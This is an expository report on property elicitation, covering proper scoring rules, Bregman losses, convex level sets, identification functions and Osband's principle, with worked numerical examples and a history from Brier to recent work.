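# Which properties of a probability distribution a loss function can elicit, and what polyhedral losses elicit

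## Forecasts, losses and the properties they reveal

Property elicitation, a branch of statistics and decision theory, studies how the penalty for forecasting errors determines what a forecaster will report. A forecaster holds a probability distribution p over the possible values of an uncertain quantity, announces a report r, and incurs a loss L(r, y) when the outcome is y. The forecaster knows the loss function L in advance and, to minimize the average loss, will choose the report with the lowest expected loss under p. Depending on L, that report may be the mean of p, its median, its most likely outcome, or a feature with no standard name.

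The oldest losses of this kind, the proper scoring rules that go back to the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950, elicit the whole distribution, which is often more than a decision requires. In *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, Frongillo and Kash (2012) give the example of a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for whom the expected value of tomorrow's rainfall, or a yes or no, would be enough.

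Economists treat the same problem as one of incentives. In *Elicitability*, Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2025) describe a regulator who wants to know on what fraction of patients a new drug works. The company could falsify the results of its own trials, and the regulator can test only one patient. Let x be 1 if the drug works on that patient and 0 if not. If the regulator pays the company 1 − (μ − x)² for reporting μ, the company earns the most on average by reporting the mean of its belief about the fraction. In machine learning, the forecaster is a fitted function. As Frongillo and Waggoner explain in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, a survey of the field, most learning algorithms pick the function with the smallest total loss on the data, so the choice of loss determines which feature of the outcome the function predicts.

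### The mean and the median

A parcel arrives on time with probability 0.3, one day late with probability 0.5 and eight days late with probability 0.2. The mean delay is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.1 days. The median is 1 day, since at most half the probability lies on each side of it. A forecaster asked for a single number could report either.

Under squared error, L(r, y) = (r − y)², the expected loss for any distribution with mean m works out as

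E(r − Y)² = (r − m)² + Var(Y).

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only at r = m, so squared error elicits the mean.

Under absolute error, L(r, y) = |r − y|, raising the report by a small amount adds that amount to the loss for every outcome at or below the report and subtracts it for every outcome above. Expected loss therefore falls as long as more than half the probability lies above the report, and rises once more than half lies at or below it. For the parcel, expected loss falls at a rate of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 between zero and one day, then rises at a rate of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so it is lowest at one day, the median.

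| Report | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day (the median) | 10.10 | 1.70 |
| 2.1 days (the mean) | 8.89 | 2.36 |

The gap can change which forecaster scores better. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulates 100,000 days of a volatile asset whose value each day is the square of a normal variable with mean zero and variance σ², where σ² changes from day to day. Each day's value has mean σ² and median about 0.455σ². One simulated forecaster knew σ² every day and reported the mean. Another, the pessimist, knew nothing and always reported 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. With the same information, the informed forecaster could have reduced its absolute error to 0.86 by reporting the median.

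Gneiting recommends either disclosing the loss before the forecaster reports, or naming the feature wanted and then using a loss that fits it. Common practice was less strict. Gneiting counted 32 papers in the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting* that compared forecasts by an average loss; 21 used squared error, 10 used absolute error and 8 used absolute percentage error, and some used more than one.

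### What it means to elicit a property

A property is a map Γ that assigns to each distribution p the correct report, or the set Γ(p) of correct reports. The mean is a property, and so are the median and the variance. The level set of a report r is the set of all distributions for which r is correct, {p : r ∈ Γ(p)}. A loss L elicits Γ when, for every p under consideration, the reports that minimise expected loss are exactly the correct ones:

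Γ(p) = argmin over r of E L(r, Y), with Y drawn from p.

A property is elicitable if some loss elicits it. *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner, 2022) states the definitions in this form, with a set of correct reports for each distribution.

The definition requires the correct reports to be exactly the minimisers of expected loss. If they only had to be among the minimisers, a constant loss would elicit the mean, the variance and every other property, because no report would be worse than any other. Azrieli and colleagues make the same point about payments, noting that it is trivial to build a scheme under which honesty is merely one of the best options. The weaker condition can also hold for sensible losses. Every median minimises expected absolute error, so the smallest median is always among the minimisers,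 but a forecaster whose distribution has several medians has no reason to report the smallest.

A distribution can have several medians when its probability splits evenly. Let Y be the toss of a fair coin, recorded as 0 or 1. Every report between 0 and 1 has an expected absolute error of one half, and every one is a median. Several reports can also be optimal when only finitely many are allowed. For example, suppose the task is to guess which of two labels will occur, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one (the 0–1 loss). Both guesses are optimal when the labels are equally likely.

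*Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways to treat such ties. In selective elicitation the forecaster reports any single member of the correct set, and in exhaustive elicitation the forecaster reports the entire set. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, no property with ties is elicitable in both senses. Quantiles, including the median, are selectively elicitable and so not exhaustively elicitable. Using a rule to pick one quantile from the set, such as the smallest, does not in general give an elicitable property either. The definition above is the selective one, and "elicit" has that sense from here on.

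Elicitation also requires that the expected loss have a minimum. The logistic loss, a common choice for classification, is log(1 + exp(−yu)) for a real-valued report u and a label y of −1 or 1. If a forecaster is certain that y = 1, increasing u always lowers the loss, so no report is best and the loss elicits nothing at that distribution. Whether a property can be elicited also depends on which distributions are allowed. No loss elicits the variance over all distributions on a few numbers, but if the mean is known to be zero, the variance equals the mean of Y², and the loss (r − y²)² elicits it.

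### The triangle of distributions

A distribution over three outcomes is three non-negative numbers that add up to 1. All such triples can be drawn as the points of an equilateral triangle, called the probability simplex. Each corner represents certainty about one outcome, and the centre is the uniform distribution. At any point, the probability of an outcome is the distance from the side opposite its corner, divided by the triangle's height, so on that side the outcome has probability 0. The simplex is a line segment for two outcomes, a tetrahedron for four, and a higher-dimensional equivalent for more.

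The triangle's corners correspond to the parcel's delays of 0, 1 and 8 days, which have probabilities a, b and c. The mean delay is b + 8c. The distributions with a mean of 2.1 lie on the line b + 8c = 2.1 across the triangle, and other means give parallel lines. So the level sets of the mean are thin slices of the triangle, one for each value.

For the median, by contrast, 1 day is correct whenever a and c are both at most one half. This condition cuts off two small triangles at the corners for 0 and 8 days and leaves a parallelogram, which contains the parcel's distribution (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The small triangle where a is at least one half is the level set of 0 days. It shares an edge with the parallelogram where a equals one half, and on that edge 0 days, 1 day and anything between them are all correct. Ties like these lie on boundaries, which have length but no area. *Smoothed Elicitation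 Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026) notes the same of properties with finitely many values.

### Why the lowest expected loss is concave

For a fixed report r, the expected loss is

L(r; p) = Σ p(y) L(r, y),

where the sum runs over the outcomes. The probabilities enter only as multipliers of fixed charges, so expected loss is linear in p, however strangely L depends on r. Over the triangle, each report gives a flat sheet whose height at each corner is the charge for that outcome. A forecaster at the point p looks for the lowest sheet above that point. The height of the lowest sheet is the Bayes risk, B(p) = inf over r of L(r; p), the smallest expected loss that anyone with the belief p can attain.

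The shape of B matters for everything that follows, and describing it takes three definitions. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points; the triangle is convex, and so is the parallelogram inside it. A function f is convex if its graph never rises above the chord between two of its points,

f(λx + (1 − λ)x′) ≤ λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(x′) for every λ between 0 and 1.

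It is concave if the inequality runs the other way.

The Bayes risk is always concave. By linearity, the expected loss of any report r under a mixture of p and p′, with weights λ and 1 − λ, is λL(r; p) + (1 − λ)L(r; p′). This is at least λB(p) + (1 − λ)B(p′), because no report has an expected loss below B(p) under p or below B(p′) under p′. The bound holds for every r, so it also holds for the Bayes risk of the mixture. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) give essentially this argument for reports of whole distributions in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. As an illustration, suppose a biased coin selects p with probability λ and p′ otherwise, and the outcome is then drawn from the selected distribution. A forecaster who sees the coin and reports optimally has an expected loss of λB(p) + (1 − λ)B(p′), while one who reports optimally without seeing it has an expected loss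 equal to the Bayes risk of the mixture. Concavity means that seeing the coin never increases the optimal expected loss.

Let q be the probability of 1 when the outcome is either 0 or 1. Under squared error, the best report is q and the Bayes risk is the variance, q(1 − q), which is a smooth function of q. Under absolute error, the Bayes risk is the smaller of q and 1 − q, which is piecewise linear in q with a sharp peak at one half. Polyhedral losses, which are convex and piecewise linear in the report, typically have piecewise linear Bayes risks like this one.

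### Subgradients

At the peak of the tent there is no derivative, and the theory needs something to put in its place. A subgradient of a convex function G at a point t is a slope d such that

G(t′) ≥ G(t) + d · (t′ − t) for every t′.

In words, the linear function through the point (t, G(t)) with slope d never lies above G. When t has several coordinates, d has the same number, and the dot denotes an inner product. The set of all subgradients at t is the subdifferential. Where G is smooth, the subdifferential contains only the ordinary gradient.

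The standard example is G(x) = |x|. The only subgradient is 1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left. At zero, the condition becomes |x| ≥ d · x for all x, which holds exactly when −1 ≤ d ≤ 1, so the subdifferential there is the interval [−1, 1]. A line through the corner of the V with any of these slopes never rises above the graph.

This example already describes medians. The Bayes risk under absolute error is a concave tent, and its negative is the convex function |q − ½| − ½, which is the same V moved sideways and down. A report r between 0 and 1 has expected absolute error r + q(1 − 2r), and the negative of this is a line in q with slope 2r − 1. When q is below one half, the only optimal report is 0 and the only subgradient is −1. When q is above one half, the only optimal report is 1 and the only subgradient is 1. When q is exactly one half, every report from 0 to 1 is optimal, and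 the slopes 2r − 1 cover every number from −1 to 1, which is the full subdifferential. Each optimal report matches one subgradient, and the tie among medians occurs at the corner of the V.

### Names, signs and the two questions

Several fields developed this material separately, and their vocabularies still differ. Much of the statistics literature calls a property a "functional". *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) uses that word, and calls a loss that elicits a functional "strictly consistent". Economists speak of mechanisms, payments and incentive compatibility. Some authors penalize the forecaster and others reward them. Reversing the sign of a loss gives a score to be maximized, and turns the concave Bayes risk into a convex function. Waghmare and Ziegel find both conventions in the literature on scoring rules, and report that most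 recent work treats lower scores as better. They say "loss function" would be the right name under that convention, but doubt that anyone can now change the habit. This report uses losses, where lower is better, and says that a loss elicits a property.

A central question in the subject is which properties are elicitable. Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues (2014) address it in *Elicitation and Identification of Properties*. The elicitable properties are exactly those that one can estimate by minimising average loss on data, so the answer determines what a large family of statistical methods can estimate. Frongillo and Kash (2015) show in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* that the level sets of the variance on the triangle are curves. The variance is not elicitable because of this curvature.

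Every elicitable property is elicited by more than one loss. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change which reports are optimal. Less trivially, |r³ − y³| elicits the median just as |r − y| does, because cubing preserves the order of the outcomes. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) notes that a property typically has a whole class of such losses and examines which of them are preferable. The choice doesn't matter to a forecaster who knows the true distribution, since the same report is optimal under all of them. But real forecasters are imperfect, and two losses that elicit the same property can rank two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, however much data accumulates.

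## 1950 to 2007: scoring rules as tangents to a convex function

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters had learned to adjust their forecasts to improve their scores. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) observed that it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to analyse the weather, and that a forecaster might then announce something other than what he expected. Brier proposed asking for probabilities and scoring them by their squared errors. For each class of weather, such as rain or no rain, the error is the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if that class occurred and 0 if it did not. The score is the sum of the squared errors across classes, averaged over all the forecasts. Perfect forecasts score 0, and complete confidence in the wrong class every time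 scores 2.

Brier's article gives ten forecasts of rain with a score of 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster with no skill who said 0.3 each time would have scored 0.42. Always saying 0.2 would have scored 0.44, and always saying "no rain" would have scored 0.6. Brier stated without proof that the best constant forecast is the observed frequency. He supported the wider claim that the score encourages honest probabilities by appealing to experience, saying that forecasters who used only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would soon find that this hurt their scores.

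In 1952 the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a different score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster had given to the outcome that occurred. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the general idea of a proper score back at least to Good's article. Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy apparently introduced the word "proper" in 1968.

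The computer scientist John McCarthy addressed the general question in "Measures of the Value of Information" (1956). In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the problem involved a client who pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the actual weather. The payments must make the weatherman reveal the probabilities he really holds. The 1956 article characterised the payment rules that do this when there are finitely many outcomes. McCarthy also recalled an error in the case of two outcomes, though he never understood exactly what it was.

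The statistician Leonard Savage extended the question to expected values in "Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations" (1971). Sono records in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (2006), a commentary on the article's last section, that the article grew out of at least ten years of discussion with the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, and that Savage died the month before it appeared. Savage wrote proper scores as tangents to a convex function, but called his formula "figurative". Gneiting and Raftery later made it rigorous.

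### The tangent representation

A score is a loss with its sign reversed, so the forecaster now wants a high number. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. The forecaster believes p, reports a distribution r, and has the expected score

S(r; p) = Σ p(y) S(r, y).

The score is proper if S(p; p) ≥ S(r; p) for all p and r, and strictly proper if equality holds only when r = p. Leaving aside infinite scores for the moment, the central theorem is that S is proper if and only if there is a convex function G on the set of distributions, with a subgradient d_r at each r, such that

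S(r, y) = G(r) + d_r(y) − E_r[d_r(Y)].

Here d_r(y) is the component of the subgradient that belongs to outcome y, and E_r is the average over outcomes drawn from r.

To see that every such score is proper, take the expectation of the formula under the true belief p:

S(r; p) = G(r) + d_r · (p − r).

The right-hand side is at most G(p) by the definition of a subgradient. It equals G(p) when the report is honest, because p − r is then zero, so no other report does better.

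For the converse, let S be any proper score and let G(p) = S(p; p), the expected score of an honest forecaster. Because S is proper, G(p) is the maximum of S(r; p) over all reports r. G is therefore the negative of the Bayes risk, so it is convex. The linear function S(r; ·) never exceeds G and equals it at r, so its coefficients, the scores S(r, y), form a subgradient of G at r. Substituting d_r(y) = S(r, y) into the formula gives back S(r, y), because the first and last terms cancel.

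For three outcomes, the graph of G is a bowl over the triangle of distributions. With the sign reversed, each report's flat sheet becomes a plane that touches the bowl from below at the reported distribution, and the plane's height at the true belief is the expected score. No plane rises above the bowl, and the plane for the truthful report touches the bowl at the true belief, so reporting truthfully maximizes the expected score. The client can choose any convex function as G, and each choice gives a proper score.

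A forecaster's true belief is the only optimal report exactly when G is strictly convex, meaning that its graph contains no straight segment. If a forecaster who believes p scores just as well by reporting a different distribution r, the plane that touches G at r also touches it at p. Between r and p, the graph lies on or above this plane and on or below the chord. The chord lies in the plane, so the graph is straight there. Conversely, if the graph is straight between two distributions, the plane that touches it at the midpoint touches it along the whole segment, so a forecaster who believes one endpoint scores just as well by reporting the midpoint.

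All of this assumes that the forecaster maximises the expected payment. If the forecaster instead maximises the expected value of an increasing, invertible utility function u of money, the client can pay u⁻¹(S) rather than S.

### The quadratic and logarithmic scores

With two outcomes, a single number, the probability of the event, describes the whole distribution. The representation becomes

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r), S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r),

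where the second argument is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. These payments are the heights at 1 and at 0 of the line that touches G at r.

Take G(p) = p². The payments are 2r − r² if the event happens and −r² if it does not. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.5 selects the tangent at 0.5, whose height above 0.7 is 0.25 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.45. The truth earns 0.7² = 0.49. The shortfall is 0.04, the square of the 0.2 by which the report missed the belief, and the same holds in general:

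p² − [r² + 2r(p − r)] = (p − r)².

The two payments equal y − (r − y)², so this score is squared error with its sign reversed, plus y, which the forecaster cannot influence. For more outcomes, G(p) = Σ p(y)² − 1 gives Brier's score with its sign reversed, and the shortfall is the sum of the squared differences between p and r. The score of a constant forecast is its expected score when p is the observed frequency, so the best constant forecast is that frequency, which Brier's article did not prove. In his example, forecasting 0.2 when the frequency was 0.3 raises Brier's score from 0.42 to 0.44, a difference of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

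Good's logarithmic score comes from G(p) = Σ p(y) log p(y), which is Shannon's entropy with its sign reversed. The subgradient has components log r(y) + 1, and in the formula everything cancels except log r(y). A forecaster who believes p and reports r falls short by

Σ p(y) log p(y) − Σ p(y) log r(y) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/r(y)].

This is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, of p with respect to r. Frongillo and Waggoner use it to prove in one line that the score is strictly proper, since relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when r = p. For a general smooth G, the shortfall is the Bregman divergence of G, which measures how far the graph of G at p lies above the tangent at r.

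The table shows the payments and expected scores for a forecaster who believes 0.7, with natural logarithms.

| Report | Quadratic payment if the event happens | Quadratic payment if not | Expected quadratic score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 (the truth) | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 | −0.765 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.40 | −∞ |

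Both expected scores are highest at 0.7, but they fall differently as the report moves away from it. Under the quadratic score, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 have the same shortfall. Under the logarithmic score, the shortfall at 0.9 is nearly twice that at 0.5, and a report of certainty receives an infinite penalty if it proves wrong. The quadratic shortfall also stays the same when the belief p and the report r are swapped, so believing 0.7 and reporting 0.5 gives the same shortfall as believing 0.5 and reporting 0.7. The logarithmic score lacks this symmetry. Savage showed that for two outcomes any proper score with this symmetry must have a shortfall proportional to (p − r)².

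The linear score, which pays the forecaster the reported probability r(y) of the outcome y, is improper. If the forecaster believes an event has probability 0.7, the expected payment for reporting r is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r, so the best report is 1. Doubling the payment and subtracting Σ r(y)², a charge for concentrated reports, gives the quadratic score, under which the honest report is best. For density forecasts, José Bernardo showed in 1979 that, under regularity conditions, a proper score that uses only the density at the observed value must be a non-negative multiple of the logarithmic score plus a term that does not depend on the report.

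### Scores as shares in a decision

McCarthy's 1956 article then considered a harder problem, in which the weatherman can run experiments at his own expense and the client wants him to run exactly those that the client would pay for. In the letter to Shubik, McCarthy summarised the solution as selling the weatherman the business and adding a fair side bet on the weather at the prior probabilities.

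The tangent picture explains why this works. Suppose the business is a market stall that earns 10 on a dry day, loses 5 on a wet one, and earns nothing if it stays closed. If the probability of dry weather is q, the expected profit from opening is 10q − 5(1 − q) = 15q − 5, so the owner's best expected profit is the larger of 0 and 15q − 5. This convex function, which has a corner at q = 1/3, serves as G. The side bet adds a linear function of q, which tilts the graph without changing its curvature. An experiment will change the weatherman's belief, but the possible new beliefs average to the current one, so the side bet has the same expected value with or without the experiment. The benefit of experimenting therefore comes entirely from the stall, and the weatherman values each experiment as the owner would.

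The stall's G consists of two straight pieces, so the score is proper but not strictly proper. Every report above one third means opening the stall, so all such reports get the same score. The zero-one score, which is 1 when the outcome the forecaster called most likely occurs, behaves the same way. Its G is the largest of the probabilities, and reports of 0.6 and 0.9 get the same score.

Consider a decision in which acting is right if the probability of an event exceeds a threshold t. Failing to act when the event happens brings a loss of 1 − t, and acting when it does not happen brings a loss of t. Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that strictly proper scores for a yes-or-no event combine many such decisions, and Gneiting and Raftery give a version of the theorem. Under mild continuity conditions, every proper score for such an event equals the score of a perfect forecast minus a weighted total,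 over all thresholds, of the losses from acting on the forecast. Where G is smooth, the weight on the threshold t is the second derivative G″(t).

For G(p) = p² the weight is 2 at every threshold. For the logarithmic score it is 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. These weights explain the difference in the table. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.9 makes the wrong choice at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, while one who reports 0.5 makes it at thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7. The quadratic score weights the two ranges equally, and the logarithmic score gives more weight to the higher one. Choosing between the two scores is in effect judging which decisions the forecast will be used for.

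### Beyond finitely many outcomes

McCarthy and Savage dealt with finite sets of outcomes. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, used convex analysis to extend McCarthy's result to distributions that have a density on the real line, as Waghmare and Ziegel note. The theorem in Gneiting and Raftery's paper, a technical report that became a journal article in 2007, holds for outcomes of any kind and for any convex class of distributions over them.

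The proof is the short one given above, with sums replaced by integrals, but it must also handle infinite values. Gneiting and Raftery call a score regular if an honest forecaster's expected score is always finite and a dishonest forecaster's is either finite or −∞. Allowing −∞ lets the definition include the logarithmic score, which is −∞ when a report gives zero probability to the outcome that occurs. In the picture, the tangent becomes vertical at the edge of the triangle.

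The general theorem covers forecasts that have no ordinary density. A forecast of rainfall, for instance, usually puts a lump of probability on exactly zero and spreads the rest over positive amounts. One proper score for such forecasts, the continuous ranked probability score, applies the quadratic score to the event that rainfall is at most x, and adds up the results over every x. Written as a loss for a forecast distribution F, it equals

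E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from F. If the forecaster puts all the probability on one number, the second term vanishes and the loss is the absolute error of that number.

Meteorologists often use "skill scores", which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast, such as the historical frequency, by the largest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Murphy had shown in 1973 that, for the skill score based on Brier's score, the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

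Frongillo and Kash removed the assumption that the class of distributions is convex. They proved that any regular score that is proper on a class of distributions extends to one that is proper on all mixtures of them. Restricting the forecaster's possible beliefs therefore adds no new regular proper scores, even though there are fewer conditions to meet. For example, a client gains no new scores by knowing that the forecaster thinks only in whole percentages.

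### From distributions to expectations

Savage also asked how to elicit an expected value without asking for the whole distribution. The same picture works with the mean in place of the distribution. Let f be a strictly convex function on an interval that contains the outcomes, and pay the forecaster f(r) + f′(r)(y − r), the height at the observed y of the line that touches f at the report r. Subtracting this payment from f(y) gives a loss that is zero when r = y:

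L(r, y) = f(y) − f(r) − f′(r)(y − r).

Losses of this form are called Bregman losses. Squared error is the case f(x) = x².

To check that they elicit the mean, let Y have mean m and suppose the expectations are finite. Reporting r instead of m raises the expected loss by

E L(r, Y) − E L(m, Y) = f(m) − f(r) − f′(r)(m − r).

The right-hand side is the gap at m between f and its tangent at r. Because f is strictly convex, the gap is positive unless r = m. The gap depends on the distribution only through its mean, so two forecasters who face distributions with the same mean incur the same penalty for the same error.

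The choice of f determines how much each error adds to the expected loss. The parcel with delays of 0, 1 or 8 days had a mean delay of 2.1 days. Under squared error, reporting 1 day and reporting 3.2 days both add 1.21, since each misses the mean by 1.1. With f(x) = x log x, the loss is y log(y/r) − y + r, and the low report adds 0.46 while the high one adds 0.22. Both losses elicit the mean, and a forecaster who is unsure of the mean minimizes either expected loss by reporting the mean's expected value.

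The Bregman losses are also the only ones that elicit the mean, given some regularity. Suppose that L(r, y) has a continuous derivative L′(r, y) with respect to the report, that a perfect report costs nothing, and that every distribution on finitely many points of the interval is possible. Choose outcomes a and b on either side of r, with probabilities that make r their mean. Since r is then the best report, the expected derivative there is zero:

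(b − r) L′(r, a) + (r − a) L′(r, b) = 0.

Rearranging shows that L′(r, a)/(r − a) = L′(r, b)/(r − b). The left side does not involve b and the right side does not involve a, so the ratio depends only on r. Call it h(r). For every outcome,

L′(r, y) = h(r)(r − y).

The expected loss therefore has slope h(r)(r − m). The function h cannot be negative on an interval, because a mean inside that interval would be a local maximum of the expected loss, and it cannot be zero on an interval, because a mean there would tie with other reports. So h is the second derivative of a strictly convex function f. Integrating L′ from y to r, starting from a loss of zero at r = y, gives the Bregman formula for that f. If a perfect report may have nonzero loss, the formula gains only a term that depends on y alone.

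Absolute error fails this test because its slope is 1 or −1 however far the report is from the outcome, whereas a loss for the mean must have a slope proportional to that distance. Quantiles and expectiles each have their own family of losses. Expectiles generalise the mean by weighting errors above and below the report differently.

Frongillo and Kash credit Kent Osband and Stefan Reichelstein with the first rigorous version of Savage's result, in 1985. Osband and Reichelstein also extended the result to the expected value of any function of the outcome. Banerjee, Guo and Wang (2005) and Abernethy and Frongillo (2012) proved similar theorems under other assumptions. The formula also works for several expectations at once, with f a convex function of several variables and a subgradient in place of f′. This version includes the scoring rules for finitely many outcomes, because the probability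 of an outcome is the expected value of a variable that is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. A report of the whole distribution is therefore a report of several means. Replacing y with the list of these variables' values, a single 1 and the rest 0, turns the payment f(r) + f′(r)(y − r) into the tangent formula for proper scores.

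## 1985 to 2018: convex level sets and real-valued properties

Savage and his successors worked out which losses elicit the expected value. In his doctoral thesis at Berkeley, "Providing Incentives for Better Cost Forecasting" (1985), Kent Osband asked which other properties a loss can elicit. He never published the thesis, though Gneiting calls it fundamental. In 2008 Nicolas Lambert, David Pennock and Yoav Shoham studied the same question for finitely many outcomes and coined the word "elicitable". According to *Convex Elicitation of Continuous Properties* (Finocchiaro and Frongillo, 2018), they independently rediscovered several of Osband's results. One of those results is a simple test that rules out many properties.

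### Mixing two distributions

Suppose that a loss L elicits a property, and that the report t is correct for two distributions p and p′. Then no report r has a lower expected loss than t under either of them. Expected loss is linear in the distribution, so for the mixture m = λp + (1 − λ)p′,

L(t; m) = λL(t; p) + (1 − λ)L(t; p′) ≤ λL(r; p) + (1 − λ)L(r; p′) = L(r; m).

So t is optimal for the mixture too, and since L elicits the property, t is correct for it. The level set of t is therefore convex. Intuitively, a forecaster who would report t under either of two hypotheses must also report t when unsure which one holds.

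The proof holds whatever the shape of the loss or the kind of outcome. It also covers distributions with several correct reports. Equality holds above only if r is optimal for both p and p′, so when p and p′ share a correct report, the correct reports for their mixture are exactly the ones they share.

The variance fails the test. An outcome certain to be 0 and an outcome certain to be 2 both have variance 0, but their even mixture has mean 1 and variance 1. Any loss that made 0 the best report for both sure outcomes would also make 0 a best report for the mixture, where the correct report is 1. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) notes that the variance fails even when there are only two possible outcomes. An event with probability q has variance q(1 − q), which is 0.16 at q = 0.2 and q = 0.8 but 0.25 at q = 0.5.

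Two elicitable properties can also add up to one that is not elicitable. Gneiting's example is the sum of two different quantiles. One such sum adds the lower and upper quartiles, the points with a quarter and three quarters of the probability below them. If the outcome is certain to be 3, the quartiles are 3 and 3, which sum to 6. If the outcome is 0 with probability 0.3 and 6 with probability 0.7, the quartiles are 0 and 6, which also sum to 6. The even mixture of these two distributions gives 0, 3 and 6 the probabilities 0.15, 0.5 and 0.35. Its quartiles are 3 and 6, which sum to 9, so the level set for 6 is not convex. Conditional value at risk, which banks use to measure the average size of their worst losses, also has level sets that are not convex.

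### Identification functions

On the triangle of distributions, the level sets of the mean are line segments, and a single linear equation describes each one. An identification function supplies such an equation for every report. It is a function V(r, y) with

E V(r, Y) = 0 exactly when r is the correct report.

A property that has an identification function is called identifiable. The table gives three examples from Gneiting, where 1{y ≤ r} equals 1 if y ≤ r and 0 otherwise, and b is a positive function.

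| Property | V(r, y) | Expected value of V |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | r − y | r − E Y |
| α-quantile | 1{y ≤ r} − α | P(Y ≤ r) − α |
| Ratio E a(Y) / E b(Y) | r b(y) − a(y) | r E b(Y) − E a(Y) |

To illustrate the ratio, suppose half of a courier's days are quiet, with 10 parcels of which 1 is late, and half are busy, with 90 parcels of which 27 are late. The daily share of late parcels averages 0.2, but the share among all parcels is 14/50 = 0.28. If a(y) is the number of late parcels and b(y) is the total number of parcels, then V(0.28, y) is 2.8 − 1 = 1.8 on a quiet day and 25.2 − 27 = −1.8 on a busy one, so its expected value is zero.

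The quantile's identification function works only for some distributions. If the outcome has a density that is positive throughout its range, P(Y ≤ r) rises continuously and equals α at exactly one report. For the parcel with delays of 0, 1 or 8 days, P(Y ≤ r) jumps from 0.3 to 0.8 at one day, so it never equals 0.5.

In all three rows, the expected value of V is positive when the report is too high and negative when it is too low. Steinwart and colleagues call such a function oriented. They prove that if a continuous real-valued property on a convex class of distributions has convex level sets and an identification function V, then V or −V is oriented.

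An identification function V can also be used to estimate a property from data without a loss function. Setting the average of V over the observations to zero and solving for r gives what econometricians call a method-of-moments estimate, as *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* explains. Multiplying V by any nonzero function of r leaves the solution unchanged.

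Every identifiable property has convex level sets, because if E V(r, Y) is zero under two distributions, it is zero under all their mixtures. The variance therefore has no identification function either.

### Osband's principle

When a loss is smooth in the report, its expected value has slope zero at the best report. The derivative of the loss with respect to r thus behaves much like an identification function. Osband showed that it is one, up to a weight. If V identifies a property and L elicits it, then under regularity conditions

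d/dr E L(r, Y) = h(r) E V(r, Y),

where the weight h(r) depends on the report but not on the distribution.

To see why, fix a report r inside the range of the property and consider the triangle of distributions over three outcomes. The slope of the expected loss at r and the expected value of V(r, y) are both linear functions on this triangle. The expected value of V is zero exactly on the level set of r, which is a line segment across the triangle. The slope is zero there too, because r minimizes expected loss for every distribution on that segment. Two linear functions that vanish on the same line differ only by a constant factor, and that factor is h(r). The previous section derived the Bregman losses for the case V(r, y) = r − y, where h was the second derivative of a convex function.

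The argument needs enough distributions to determine the line. For real-valued properties, *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) requires that, for every interior report, the class contain a distribution with positive expected V and one with negative expected V. It also requires the expected V to vary continuously with the report.

Osband's principle restricts the possible losses but does not show that any of them works. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) stresses that the principle's conditions are only necessary, though they often point to a suitable loss. It adds that sufficient conditions are harder to find when the report consists of several numbers. When the report is a single number and V is oriented, it is enough that h is never negative and not identically zero on any interval, as with the mean.

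### From an identification function to a loss

Reading the principle backwards gives a recipe for losses. Choose a positive weight w and a starting point r₀, and integrate:

L(r, y) = ∫ from r₀ to r of w(t) V(t, y) dt.

Adding any function of y alone changes nothing of substance. For two reports r < r′, exchanging the expectation and the integral gives

E L(r′, Y) − E L(r, Y) = ∫ from r to r′ of w(t) E V(t, Y) dt.

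If V is oriented, the integrand is positive when both reports lie above the correct one, so the higher report has the larger expected loss. When both lie below, the integrand is negative, so the lower report has the larger expected loss. Of two reports on the same side of the correct one, the nearer therefore always has the smaller expected loss. Elicitation requires only that the correct report have the smallest expected loss. Steinwart and colleagues, following Lambert, call losses with the stronger property order sensitive.

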